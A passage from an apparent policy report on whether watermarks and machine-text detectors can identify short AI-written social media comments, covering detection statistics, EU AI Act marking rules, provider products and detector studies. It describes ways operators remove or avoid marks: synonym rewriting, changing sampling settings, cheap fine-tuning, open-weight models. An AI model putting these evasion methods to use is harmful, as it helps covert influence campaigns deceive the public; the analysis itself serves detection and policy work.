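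The 65% green share in the worked example assumed an even choice at every token, which favors the detector. If half the tokens in a post are forced and the rest are even choices, the share falls to 57.5%. At the 1% threshold, the detector then catches about one in twelve marked posts of 50 tokens. To catch 80% of marked posts, it needs posts of about 440 tokens.

Slogans and stock replies are the easiest comments to write in bulk, and they hold the least watermark signal because the model has hardly any choice of words. An operator who wants a slogan usually puts it in the prompt, and the model copies it. A hashtag such as #capacityauction splits into several tokens, and once the first is there, the rest are forced. "Thank you, Mr President" is nearly as fixed. A short personal story leaves much more choice. The toll comment, for example, could have said the council found money for a statue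 or for a car park. Repeating a slogan doesn't add signal, because detectors normally score each combination of preceding tokens and next token only once. A slogan that appears in fifty posts still counts once if someone tests those posts together.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI released its own watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations.

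textGrain's distinguishing feature is an explicit limit on how much of the model's randomness the key may use up. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), a Chinese newspaper interview with Li Xiang, the first author of OpenAI's technical report, gives a simplified case. The model is equally likely to choose "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so the two words stay equally likely across all keys. Under any single key, the entropy of the choice drops from 1 bit to 0.88, so the mark has used 12% of it. The rest is left so that a user who asks the same question twice can get two different answers.

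Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) describe the full mechanism in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*. The software uses a key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into blocks and fill a table with random-looking numbers, with one row for each block and several columns. It chooses a column, makes blocks with high numbers in that column more likely, within a set limit, and then picks a block and draws a token from it. The detector looks up each token's number in the table and converts it into a value Y that is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in unmarked text. It then adds −log(1 − Y) over all the tokens. High values of Y are more common in marked text, so the sum is larger than expected for unmarked text.

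Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones, at a target false positive rate of 1%. Detection was "substantially lower" for subjects that leave less freedom in wording, such as mathematics.

According to 樊, OpenAI detected 92% of watermarks in 400-token passages, but only 66% after a tenth of the words were replaced with synonyms and 17% after a quarter were replaced. Detection fell partly because the detector needs the four tokens before each token as well as the token itself. If the replacements fall at random and every word is one token, changing a tenth of the words leaves on average about 59% of these five-token windows intact, and changing a quarter leaves about 24%. Rewriting the whole text, or translating it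 with a tool that adds no watermark, replaces nearly all of them. OpenAI's passages were six or seven times as long as a full-length tweet, so a short post has much less signal to lose.

Predictable wording weakens textGrain more than it weakens some older schemes, such as Gumbel-max, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022 and in which the key fully determines each choice of token. Let Δ be the probability that the model picks anything other than its likeliest token, which is small in stock phrases. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that the length of unedited text needed for detection grows roughly as 1/Δ² for textGrain, if its table has a fixed number of columns, and as 1/Δ for Gumbel-max. When Δ is 0.1, these values are 100 and 10, each multiplied by a constant that the theory doesn't specify. The proofs concern texts that grow without limit, so they can't supply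 a detection rate for a tweet.

### How far the figures carry over

The detection rates reported from OpenAI's tests start at 200 tokens, but the green-list formula can be used to estimate rates for shorter texts. An 80% detection rate at 200 tokens corresponds to a green share of about 61%, and a watermark that strong would be detected in roughly a fifth of 50-token posts at the same false positive rate. This is only a rough guide, since the formula also predicts 98% detection at 400 tokens, where OpenAI measured 95%. The formula does not account for differences in how predictable real passages are.

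Test conditions can shift these rates a good deal. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, reports tests on watermarked 200-token answers to everyday questions, with the false positive rate set at one in 1,000, ten times stricter than OpenAI's. The researchers detected 89% of the answers marked with SynthID-Text and the same share of those marked with textGrain, more than OpenAI reported for its own method at the easier setting. They used a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and a sampling setting that keeps the full variety of its word choices. A detection rate is therefore close to meaningless without the model, the kind of text and the settings.

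The same paper tested watermarks under speculative decoding, which providers use to speed up their service. A small model drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks the whole draft at once and replaces what it rejects. The replacements made up about a third of the text in Meta's experiments, and they either lose the mark or carry it under a different key. SynthID-Text's detection rate fell from 89% to 50%, and textGrain's from 89% to 67%. With a method from OpenAI's report, textGrain reached 84%, but the service then produced 5% fewer tokens per round. Meta tested its own versions of its competitors' schemes and was promoting a scheme of its own. Still, any provider that uses speculative decoding faces this problem, and a short post has too few tokens to make up for the loss.

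### Sharper tests

Several groups have tried to get more evidence from the same number of tokens. One approach gives less weight to forced tokens. A second language model estimates how much choice there was at each token, and the detector gives "Mathematica" little weight and "overcast" more. TextSeal, Meta's earlier watermark, offers this as an option.

To keep answers varied, TextSeal switched at random between two keys. Because the detector could not identify which key had produced a token, it averaged the scores from both. This reduced the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √2, as much as discarding half the text would. Sander and colleagues avoid this loss by merging the two keys into one before the model picks a word. At a false positive rate of one in 1,000 and with equally varied output, the new version's detection rate for 100-token answers is 8 to 22 percentage points higher than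 the old one's.

Mistral reported on 2 December 2026 that its scheme detects between 91% and 95% of marked 256-token answers at a false positive rate of one in 1,000, ahead of SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2 under comparable conditions. Its detector also finds more marks than Meta's in the same TextSeal outputs, so part of the gain comes from the detector. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee propose another detector for textGrain that counts the tokens scoring above each of several levels instead of just adding up their scores. They prove that its miss rate falls faster as the text gets longer. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) presents two watermarks designed for predictable text such as code.

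*Look It Up* (2026) makes the most direct claim about social media. It presents a watermark that carries a message of up to 24 bits, enough for about 16 million different labels, and recommends it for short comments, product reviews and social media posts. For most of the models tested, the detector recovered the message almost every time from texts of only 127 tokens, or about 95 words. This is a strong result for such a short text, but the text is still twice as long as the toll comment and ten times as long as the Philippine ones. The separate test of marked against unmarked text used Llama 2 7B, an old and small model whose wording is probably less predictable than a current model's.

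Sander and colleagues prove that no distortion-free watermark can provide more evidence per token than the entropy it removes from the model's output. Measured in bits, a false positive rate of 1% requires roughly 6.6 bits of evidence, since 2 to the power of 6.6 is about 100, and a rate of one in 100,000 requires about 16.6. In the worked example, a token yields 0.066 bits on average, so a 50-token post holds 3.3 bits, about half of what the 1% rate requires. A better test can use more of this evidence but cannot add to it. The provider could use more of the model's entropy for the watermark, but at the extreme the key would determine every word, and anyone who repeated a prompt would get the same answer. Ordinary customers would notice this long before anyone running an influence operation did.

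### One key for every post

*Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the false positive rate can depend on the provider's key, and not only on chance in each post, as assumed so far. The usual guarantee is an average over all the keys a provider might have drawn, but the provider draws one key and uses it on everything. If 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag a tenth of it, the average false positive rate is 1%, but one provider in ten has a detector with a rate of 10%, ten times what was advertised.

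The researchers tested 1,000 keys for each scheme on up to 10,000 documents from each of a dozen collections, with most documents cut to 1,000 tokens. They counted a key as bad if its false positive rate exceeded 1.5% when the target was 1%. Their reconstruction of textGrain had an average false positive rate of 1.00%, and even on the worst collection only 4.5% of its keys were bad. Green lists that depend on a single preceding token did worse, with 14.7% bad keys on the worst collection. The word "the" comes before a great many nouns, so a key that happens to make the common ones green raises the score of almost every English text.

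This problem mostly goes away with four preceding tokens, because few four-token sequences are common. The exception is text that repeats whole phrases. In the study, this was program code with standard licence notices, but on a social network it would be slogans. If 5,000 genuine supporters post the same chant, a detector with a fixed key gives every post the same score, so it flags all of them or none.

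SynthID-Text's main published detector has no formula for the false positive rate, so somebody has to set the threshold by running it on a sample of unmarked text. Dao and colleagues set it on ordinary web pages. Every key performed acceptably on other web pages from the same source, but every key performed badly on Python code, where the average key flagged more than a third of the human-written files. They suspect that Google uses this detector but could not confirm it. None of their collections consisted of social media posts, and the closest was a set of chat logs from a Linux support channel. Posts are full of slang, hashtags and half-sentences, so a provider would have to check whether a threshold set on web pages suits them.

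The recommended remedy is a much stricter threshold. For schemes whose false-positive rate is correct on average across keys, replacing a target rate α with α²/4 ensures that at most a small share of keys can be bad, whatever the text. A 1% target becomes 0.0025%. On 1,000-token passages most schemes lose little detection power, but the loss grows as the text gets shorter. In the worked example, the 50-token post would need 40 green tokens instead of 34, and the detection rate would fall from 39% to 1.6%.

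### Ten million posts

Even with a perfectly behaved key, a detector that wrongly flags less than 1% of unwatermarked posts can be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose a network checks 10 million posts of 50 tokens each, and 10,000 of them carry a watermark. At a threshold of 34 green tokens, the detector correctly flags about 3,900 posts. It also flags 0.77% of the other 9,990,000, which is about 77,000 posts, or about 20 false flags for every true one.

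Raising the threshold improves the quality of the flags and removes most of them:

| Green tokens needed out of 50 | False positive rate | False flags | Detection rate | True flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.77% | 77,000 | 39% | 3,900 |
| 38 | 0.015% | 1,500 | 6.6% | 660 |
| 41 | 0.0003% | 28 | 0.7% | 67 |

Most flags are correct once the threshold reaches 41, but the network then misses 9,933 of the 10,000 watermarked posts. Testing many posts from one account together would help by providing more tokens.

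The test is useless for searching a whole network, but it could confirm a suspicion about a single thread if something else had already raised it. Suppose that 150 of the 199 comments under the video about Mahrang Baloch had been marked, and that all were 50 tokens long. At the lowest threshold, the detector would flag about 58 of the marked comments and probably none of the 49 others.

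## Which short posts the current marking rules and products cover

Someone suspicious of a comment thread can confirm the suspicion with a watermark detector only if a provider marked the comments and they have access to the detector. Both conditions depend on EU law and how each company responds to it. Suppose that in December 2026 a contractor has a chatbot write the invented comment about the road toll, which has about 60 tokens, along with nineteen others, then posts all twenty under the names of made-up residents of an EU town.

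### Providers mark, deployers label

Article 50(2) of the AI Act applies to providers, the companies that develop an AI system and put it on the market under their own name. They must mark the system's output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form, using methods that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible". According to the European Commission, this standard takes account of the limits of each type of content, the cost and the state of the art. A provider can therefore argue that the law doesn't require a mark that no known method can make reliable.

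The duty began on 2 August 2026. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission confirms transparency code of practice as adequate* explains that a later amendment gave providers of systems already on the market, such as ChatGPT, until 2 December to comply. That period has ended, so the provider of the contractor's chatbot has a marking duty whether the system is old or new.

Article 50(4) applies to deployers, who use an AI system under their own authority for professional purposes. They must disclose that a model generated or altered a text if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. A paid contractor is probably a deployer, while an unpaid supporter posting the same comments is not. Garina notes that the Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU when people in the EU use the output.

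The toll is a matter of public interest, because the Commission's guidelines include politics and public administration. It is less clear whether a four-sentence complaint counts as "informing the public". The example in PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026) is a newspaper's AI-written summary of an article about a town council decision, which is very different from a comment under a video.

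Deployers don't have to label text if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that a fully AI-written article can therefore appear without a label. The contractor would not qualify for this exemption just by reading the comments before posting them, because the guidelines require someone with relevant expertise to examine the substance, with fact-checking as a minimum. Claims about an invented resident's pension or mother can't be fact-checked, since neither exists.

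The contractor will leave the label off because it would expose the deception. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher, but an authority would first have to find out who was behind the accounts. The social network does not have to add the missing label, because the guidelines generally don't treat a platform that only carries other people's content as a deployer. Any evidence that the toll comment was machine-written must therefore come from the provider's mark.

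### The 200-token threshold

Article 50(2) doesn't specify a technique or a minimum length. Those details are in the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary, and about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the Code as a way to demonstrate compliance. A provider that doesn't sign has to persuade the authorities that its own measures are adequate.

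For most content, the Code requires two layers of marking, signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark. Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* quotes the Code as requiring that watermark "with the exception of very short text", which the glossary defines as anything under 200 tokens. According to PPC Land, the threshold is 200 tokens because current techniques can mark a text of that length with at least basic reliability, and the drafters expect the threshold to fall as methods improve.

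Law firms disagree about what the exception means. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) states that providers need not watermark text under 200 tokens. Gleiss Lutz, a German firm, thinks the basic duty covers all content and the Code only loosens the reliability requirements for very short text. The quoted words fit Freshfields' reading better. On either reading, a provider that signed the Code does not have to make a mark in a 60-token comment reliably detectable.

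The model's output can be longer than the post, though. If the contractor asks for the twenty comments in a single request, the answer runs to about 1,200 tokens, six times the threshold, and the provider should mark it like any other long text. The contractor then cuts it into twenty pieces that each fall below the threshold. If the contractor instead requests the comments one at a time, every answer is exempt. Operators in several of the disclosed campaigns worked in batches, so the exemption may cover fewer of these comments than the 200-token figure suggests, but marking the whole batch doesn't make the mark any easier to read in the separate pieces.

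### How the drafts treated short text

In its introduction to the December 2025 draft, the European Commission (2025) was already asking for technical advice on challenging kinds of content. It included "very short texts" because marking them would reduce their quality.

According to Mondaq's *Code of practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, that draft also allowed providers to fall back on logging or fingerprinting where neither metadata nor a watermark was reliable, as with text. Fingerprinting stores a short code computed from each output instead of a full copy. Freshfields says the first draft required these measures "where necessary".

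By March 2026, the fallback of fingerprinting and logging had become optional. HSF Kramer's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes them in the second draft as measures providers could add, particularly for short outputs. The final version introduced the 200-token figure and kept both measures as voluntary supplements. PLMJ's *Informative Note* describes logging as suited to text but not enough by itself.

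Over six months, the drafters removed the duty to watermark short text and made its most obvious substitute optional. A provider can comply fully with the Code and still have no way to recognise the toll comment as its own. Some providers keep records for other reasons, such as investigating abuse, but the Code doesn't oblige them to let anybody search those records.

### What each product does with the comment

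Anthropic marks more text than it has to under the exemption. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* states that watermarks apply to all text from supported models, with no minimum length. The supported models are every model launched since August and several older ones, and their text is marked even when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the mark to one region. A toll comment from Claude Opus 5.5 would therefore carry a mark even if the contractor worked in Manila and requested the comments one at a time. But Anthropic warns that a very short passage may have too little text for a reliable signal.

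Anthropic's coverage also has gaps. Support for some older models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, is incomplete. Text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 may not carry the mark reliably if a customer changes the settings that control how varied the model's word choices are. An operator who knew this could use one line of code to turn the watermark off or at least weaken it.

Rijo reports that OpenAI announced on 5 October that it would mark text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex for eligible users in the EU over the following weeks. Customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) can turn the mark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. Timewell (2026), a Japanese company's guide to watermarking, could not confirm in early November that the mark had reached individual users.

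This approach fits influence operations badly. Most of the operators OpenAI has exposed worked outside the EU, where ChatGPT doesn't mark its text by default, even if the text is a comment meant for German readers. A contractor inside the EU could use the API and leave the marking option off. Some of the Chinese operators hid their location with VPNs, which might by chance have made them appear to be in an EU country, but OpenAI hasn't published how it decides who is eligible or whether eligible output includes answers below the Code's threshold.

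OpenAI said that the regional launch gives it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". Most of its users are not running covert campaigns, and starting small limits the harm if detector errors lead to false accusations. But the region was chosen for legal reasons, and it contains few of the operators researchers most want to detect.

Google had a working text watermark before the law required one. Information Age reports that Google already puts SynthID watermarks into most of its AI-generated text, so a toll comment from Gemini would probably carry one.

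Information Age also lists Meta and Microsoft among the companies that agreed to the Code. Meta and Mistral have published watermarking research, but that doesn't show that a comment written with either company's chatbot today carries a mark. xAI's position is even less certain. Timewell describes its chatbot, Grok, as slower than its competitors to mark text, but gives no date.

| Source of the comment | Would the 60-token comment carry a mark? | Who could check? |
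|---|---|---|
| Claude | Yes, from a supported model in any country | Organisations that Anthropic approves, and businesses checking their own Claude output |
| ChatGPT | Perhaps, for eligible users in the EU; otherwise no | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves case by case |
| OpenAI's API | Only if the customer switches marking on | The same |
| Gemini | Probably | Google, and at least the expert users whom the Code protects |
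| Meta AI | Unconfirmed | Meta, and at least the same expert users, if there is a mark |
| Mistral | Unconfirmed | Mistral, if there is a mark |
| Grok | Unconfirmed | xAI, if there is a mark |
| An open-weight model on the contractor's computer | No, unless the contractor chooses to add one | Nobody |

### Who may use the detectors

Even if the comment carries a mark, a neighbour who finds it suspicious can't test it with Anthropic's or OpenAI's detector. The Code normally requires providers to offer free detection to anyone who sees the content, but because text watermarks are less reliable, it lets providers restrict text detectors to verified experts. According to PPC Land, these experts include regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, civil society organisations and trusted flaggers (bodies whose reports of illegal content EU platforms must prioritise).

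Anthropic's detector is in private preview for much the same groups. OpenAI began taking applications to use its detector from researchers and expert organisations in October, but kept it off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". Byrne (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle*, that Scott Aaronson, who proposed the Gumbel-max watermark, was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" by the lack of effective detection tools for the public.

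Restricting access to the detector protects honest commenters. If it were public, anyone could test an opponent's posts until one came back positive. At a false positive rate of 1%, someone who tested 100 human-written comments would expect one false positive on average and have a 63% chance of at least one. Restricted access also gives operators less opportunity to edit a comment until the mark disappears.

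Neither PPC Land's list of experts nor Anthropic's includes social networks, although only they see every comment in a thread together with the accounts behind it. The lists are not exhaustive, and PPC Land notes that machine-readable marks can help very large platforms meet their separate EU duty to reduce risks to elections. But a platform has no clear right to run every new comment through a rival's detector. Google and Meta are unusual because they develop models and also own YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. They could look for their own marks in comments there, but not for Claude's or ChatGPT's.

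A positive result doesn't identify the contractor either. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it found an OpenAI watermark and gives no information about the user or the conversation. Anthropic's watermark contains nothing that could identify the user. The guidelines take the same approach, and the Code requires providers to delete submitted text as soon as the test ends. This is good for privacy, but a journalist who gets a positive result on the toll comment learns only which company's model probably wrote or edited it, not who posted it.

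### One comment and many keys

The journalist must also know which detector to use. *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem* (Hof, 2026) gives the example of a hundred companies that all host the same open model, such as DeepSeek. Each company marks the text with its own key, so a reader has to visit a hundred detectors to check one post.

The Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to solve this. They can build a shared access point that passes a query to the right detector, mark the content with a publicly readable "signpost" that names the detector, join a common detection service, or find an equally effective alternative. None of this was compulsory in December 2026, so for now an approved fact-checker may have to apply to several companies separately.

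A signpost is hard to fit into the toll comment. Hidden characters could carry it but are easy to strip out, and a signpost hidden in the wording would need the same few word choices as the watermark. A shared service could try every key instead, but each extra key raises the chance of a false positive. If a hundred independent detectors each have a false positive rate of 1%, at least one of them will flag an unmarked comment 63% of the time. To bring the combined rate back to 1%, each detector needs a rate of about 0.01%, which lowers the detection rate for a 50-token post in the earlier green-list example from 39% to about 3%. Interoperability will therefore help people check articles and essays far more than it helps them check comments.

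### Open-weight models

The contractor can avoid all these products by downloading a model and leaving out the watermarking step. In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024), Christ, Gunn and colleagues explained that existing watermarks relied on keeping the model's parameters secret, which is impossible once anyone can download them. They proposed a scheme for openly released models.

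Marks built into a model's parameters are harder to remove, but Puccetti notes that they need longer texts, so they are least useful for comments. An operator can also keep using a model that was released without a mark, since nobody can recall the copies.

The legal duty is weak here as well. Article 50(2) applies to providers of AI systems, and Garina explains that companies offering only a generative model may sign the Code without being directly bound by the article. A company that turns an open model into a public chatbot is a provider and must mark its output. A contractor who runs the model privately is not selling a system and seems to have only the deployer's duty to label, which a covert operator will ignore.

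The drafters could have asked more of model developers. Mondaq reports that under the first draft, developers were expected to build in machine-readable marking. In its comments on the second draft, the human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) listed requirements for open-weight models among four areas that needed strengthening. But Freshfields describes the final Code's requirements for model-level marking as "softened".

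Stricter rules would have affected developers who want to sell in Europe. They would have done little about the agent campaigns described earlier, since people willing to switch off a model's safeguards would presumably also remove a watermark if they could.

### Should very short text be exempt?

The case for the exemption rests on error rates. A duty to mark short text would do little good without a usable test, and a usable test on 60 tokens would need a much stronger mark. In the green-list example, catching 80% of full-length posts at a false positive rate of 1% requires a green share of about 71%, compared with the roughly 61% that OpenAI's published results imply. A 12-token comment requires about 93%, which would leave almost no choice of words. Every customer who asked for a headline or a text message would get worse writing, the loss of quality that worried the drafters in December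 2025.

The argument against exempting short text is that many influence operations produce short comments. A length exemption covers almost everything High Five posted, but not a student's essay. Operators would also know that they could avoid the rule by keeping their posts short. Lowering the threshold to 100 tokens would be a technical achievement, but even the longest post that this report counts as short would still fall below it.

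The argument about error rates is sound for reading the mark in one comment, but it is a much weaker reason to leave the mark out. Anthropic already watermarks short answers. One marked comment would prove almost nothing, but several from the same account might together contain enough text to test. If providers leave short answers unmarked, nobody can run that test later.

The Code could therefore require providers to apply their ordinary watermark to every answer, but exempt short text from any duty to guarantee detection. This would affect honest users little and preserve some evidence in comments that operators request one at a time, though it would not help with open-weight models. The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, so the drafters will have a chance to separate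 the two duties even if no watermark can yet be detected in a tweet.

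## Machine-text detectors on single posts, and tests on whole accounts

Investigators can use machine-text detectors on comments that no provider marked, but a short post provides as little evidence for a detector as for a watermark test. Because people's styles differ, a detector can also repeatedly misclassify the same person's posts.

### Two ways to score a text

Developers train a classifier on a large collection of texts labelled as human-written or machine-written. They usually start with a small pretrained language model, such as RoBERTa, and adjust it until its output separates the two groups. The classifier can use any difference between the groups, however trivial. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) compared GPT-4o's tweets with people's. When they paired a random tweet from each group, the GPT-4o tweet had more emojis at least 92% of the time.

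Other detectors measure how predictable the wording is. As Puccetti explains, language models tend to produce likely words, so a second model usually assigns a higher probability to machine-written text than to human-written text. The simplest score is the average log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the second model assigns to each. Fast-DetectGPT compares the actual words with others the model might have produced in the same places, and Binoculars compares the predictions of two open models. These methods need few or no training examples, but they work best when the measuring model resembles the one that wrote the text, which is usually unknown. They don't work on stock phrases such as "Thank you, Mr President", which are predictable whether a person or a machine wrote them.

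### Tests on Reddit, Telegram and Twitter

In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had language models impersonate real people. They selected 6,326 Reddit and Telegram users, who wrote in 17 languages, and had a model summarise each person's interests and opinions from old messages. They then asked one of two open-weight models, Gemma-3n or the much larger Qwen3-235B, to write a reply in a thread where that person had replied, matching the approximate length of the real reply. This produced 263,594 pairs of real and imitation messages.

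The table gives each detector's AUC, the probability that it scores a random machine-written post higher than a random human-written one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Detector | Up to 50 characters | 50–150 characters | Over 150 characters | Tweets from a real botnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.615 | 0.671 | 0.780 | 0.550 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.620 | 0.673 | 0.781 | 0.543 |
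| RoBERTa, trained on these imitations | 0.920 | 0.976 | 0.990 | 0.714 |

The botnet in the last column is fox8, a group of 1,140 Twitter accounts that promoted cryptocurrency and suspicious websites, apparently using ChatGPT. Yang and Menczer (2023) identified it in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* and paired it with 1,140 human accounts whose tweets dated from years before ChatGPT.

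An AUC can be roughly converted to a detection rate by assuming that the scores of human and machine posts follow bell curves of equal width. An AUC of 0.92 then corresponds to catching about 37% of machine posts at a false positive rate of 1%. At that false positive rate, the watermark test in the green-list example caught 39% of 50-token posts but only 4% of 12-token comments. So for comments of about ten words, a classifier trained on the right kind of text may do better than a watermark. On the fox8 tweets, however, an AUC of 0.714 corresponds to a detection rate of only about 6%.

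Trained classifiers often lose accuracy on text unlike their training data. Trokhymovych and colleagues trained one on another collection of social media posts, and its AUC was 0.974 on that collection but 0.582 on fox8. In their own data, posts by the larger model were harder to detect, as were posts by a model that had seen examples of how the person replied in similar threads. The best classifier's AUC was between 0.93 and 0.98 in 16 of the languages, but 0.73 in Chinese. The test included neither Urdu nor Tagalog, which operators used in the Sneer Review and High Five campaigns.

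### Fine-tuning for a few dollars

Dawkins and colleagues studied the effect of a modest effort by an operator to make generated posts sound like ordinary tweets. They collected 11,000 human tweets on eleven divisive topics, such as abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine, all written before March 2022. GPT-4o summarised each tweet's topic and stance, and several models then wrote new tweets from the summaries. The researchers left some of these models unmodified and fine-tuned (further trained) the others on 800 or 2,000 ordinary tweets about random subjects. Fine-tuning took between ten minutes and three hours per model and cost between 3 cents and $26.

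Humans wrote half the tweets in each test, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The commercial detector GPTZero correctly classified 94.5% of the tweets when the machine-written half came from ordinary GPT-4o, and 49.4% when it came from the version fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets. A RoBERTa classifier trained on output from the same model it had to detect was 99.9% accurate with ordinary GPT-4o and 71.6% accurate with the fine-tuned version. A platform would rarely have such training data, because operators don't publish their models. When the classifier was trained on ordinary GPT-4o's tweets instead, its accuracy on the fine-tuned version was 50.5%.

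Operators may not need fine-tuning to evade detectors. When the researchers gave ordinary GPT-4o a real tweet and asked for ten variations, GPTZero's accuracy was 62%. Some of the operators in OpenAI's reports worked similarly, requesting comments in batches.

People did no better. The 250 participants, recruited online, correctly identified the source of 61% of tweets in the test with ordinary GPT-4o and 54% in the test with the fine-tuned version. A moderator who rereads a flagged comment is therefore unlikely to catch the detector's mistakes from the wording alone.

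GPT-4o is an old model, so these results are weak evidence of how well a current detector handles a current model's default style. The effect of fine-tuning probably matters more, because it removed the patterns that the detectors relied on. For example, the emoji difference almost vanished.

### Minimum lengths

Developers of detectors have warned that their tools are less reliable on short text. OpenAI's 2023 classifier caught 26% of machine-written texts in a difficult English test set and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. OpenAI called it "very unreliable" below 1,000 characters, or about three and a half full-length tweets, in the announcement quoted in *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text!* The company withdrew it later that year because of its low accuracy. GPTZero, another detector, required at least 250 characters in 2023.

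Detectors now accept shorter texts, but many comments are still too short. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) used the commercial detector Pangram on posts by American election candidates. Pangram requires at least 70 tokens and works best on full sentences totalling more than 100 words. The toll comment fills a tweet but has only about 60 tokens, so the study would have had to discard it. The posts long enough to test averaged 125 tokens.

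Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, excluded LinkedIn posts of fewer than 50 words, which removed 29% of the 1.4 million they had collected. The toll comment, at 56 words, would have been long enough to include. But their detector, an open-weight model called EditLens, also classified 6.56% of posts from before ChatGPT as "AI-generated". At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 66 comments in a thread of 1,000 human-written ones.

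The errors may also affect some people more than others. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes a test of an old OpenAI detector on 59,947 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by general users. The gap is small, and some of the posts may really have been machine-written, but uneven error rates become a more serious problem when somebody tests all of a person's posts together.

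### Leaked refusals and instructions

A short post sometimes reveals its origin without any statistics. Yang and Menczer found the fox8 botnet by searching Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT used when it declined a request. The botnet's software had posted these replies without anyone reading them first. Yang and Menczer collected 1,205 such tweets from fox8, and 81% were refusals to write something harmful or negative, which partly showed what the operator had asked for.

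Even this evidence is of little use for judging an account until somebody examines the account. The search returned 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts, and in a sample of 100 accounts, 76 probably belonged to people who were quoting or sharing ChatGPT's answers. The researchers could distinguish the botnet from the other accounts because its accounts kept linking to the same three websites.

Leaks also occur in political operations. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, studied 2,646 French articles from CopyCop, a network of fake news sites belonging to the pro-Russian operation Storm-1516. They found leaked instructions on 50 of its 84 sites. One article ended with a model-generated checklist confirming that the text condemned Macron and was positive about Putin. But an operator can remove most leaks with a simple keyword filter, so leaks mainly expose careless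 operations.

### Adding up a watermark across posts

Twenty posts from one account can together be strong evidence of machine text, even if each is weak evidence alone. In the green-list example, a marked post of 50 tokens has an average z of only about 2.1. Twenty such posts have 650 green tokens on average, compared with 500 expected by chance. The surplus is twenty times as large as for one post, but the standard deviation is only √20 times as large, rising from 3.5 to 15.8. The pooled z is therefore about 9.5, which fewer than one in a billion billion unmarked accounts would reach by chance.

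Most real accounts will be less uniform. An operator may type some replies himself, copy others or use a model that leaves no mark. If a share s of the posts is marked, the average result is

z ≈ s × z₁ × √n

where z₁ is the average for one marked post and n is the number of posts. If only a third of the twenty posts are marked, z falls to about 3.2. A network that screened a million innocent accounts at that level would get roughly 800 false flags according to the bell curve, or about 870 by an exact count. It would also miss about half of the accounts it was looking for.

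The test can use a stricter threshold if the accounts have posted enough. The last column below shows how many 50-token posts it needs to catch 80% of such accounts while wrongly flagging one innocent account in a million.

| Share of posts marked | Average z with 20 posts | Posts needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.5 | 7 |
| Half | 4.7 | 28 |
| A third | 3.2 | 63 |
| A tenth | 0.9 | 695 |

Halving the marked share quadruples the number of posts needed. Shorter comments also increase that number. If each comment has 12 tokens, a fully marked account needs 29 comments, or 43 if the detector can't score the first four tokens of each.

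Experiments on long passages support the arithmetic. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2024), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, inserted 150 marked tokens into human-written passages to make texts of 600 tokens, and detection had an AUC above 0.95. This resembles an account where a quarter of the text is marked. They also had volunteers rewrite marked text to try to remove the watermark. At a false positive rate of one in 100,000, the detector still found it after about 800 tokens on average, or sixteen posts of 50 tokens. But their watermark was strong, and a commercial one would probably need more text.

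### What can go into one pool

The formula assumes that every marked post carries the same provider's key. Anthropic's detector cannot distinguish a comment marked by OpenAI from unmarked text. If an operator spread twenty posts evenly over three providers, each provider's detector would therefore give a z of about 3.2, instead of the 9.5 that one detector would give if all twenty came from the same provider. A shared detection service could recover some of the loss by adding the three scores and dividing by √3, which gives about 5.5. Providers would have to share their scores, because three separate "no watermark found" results cannot be added.

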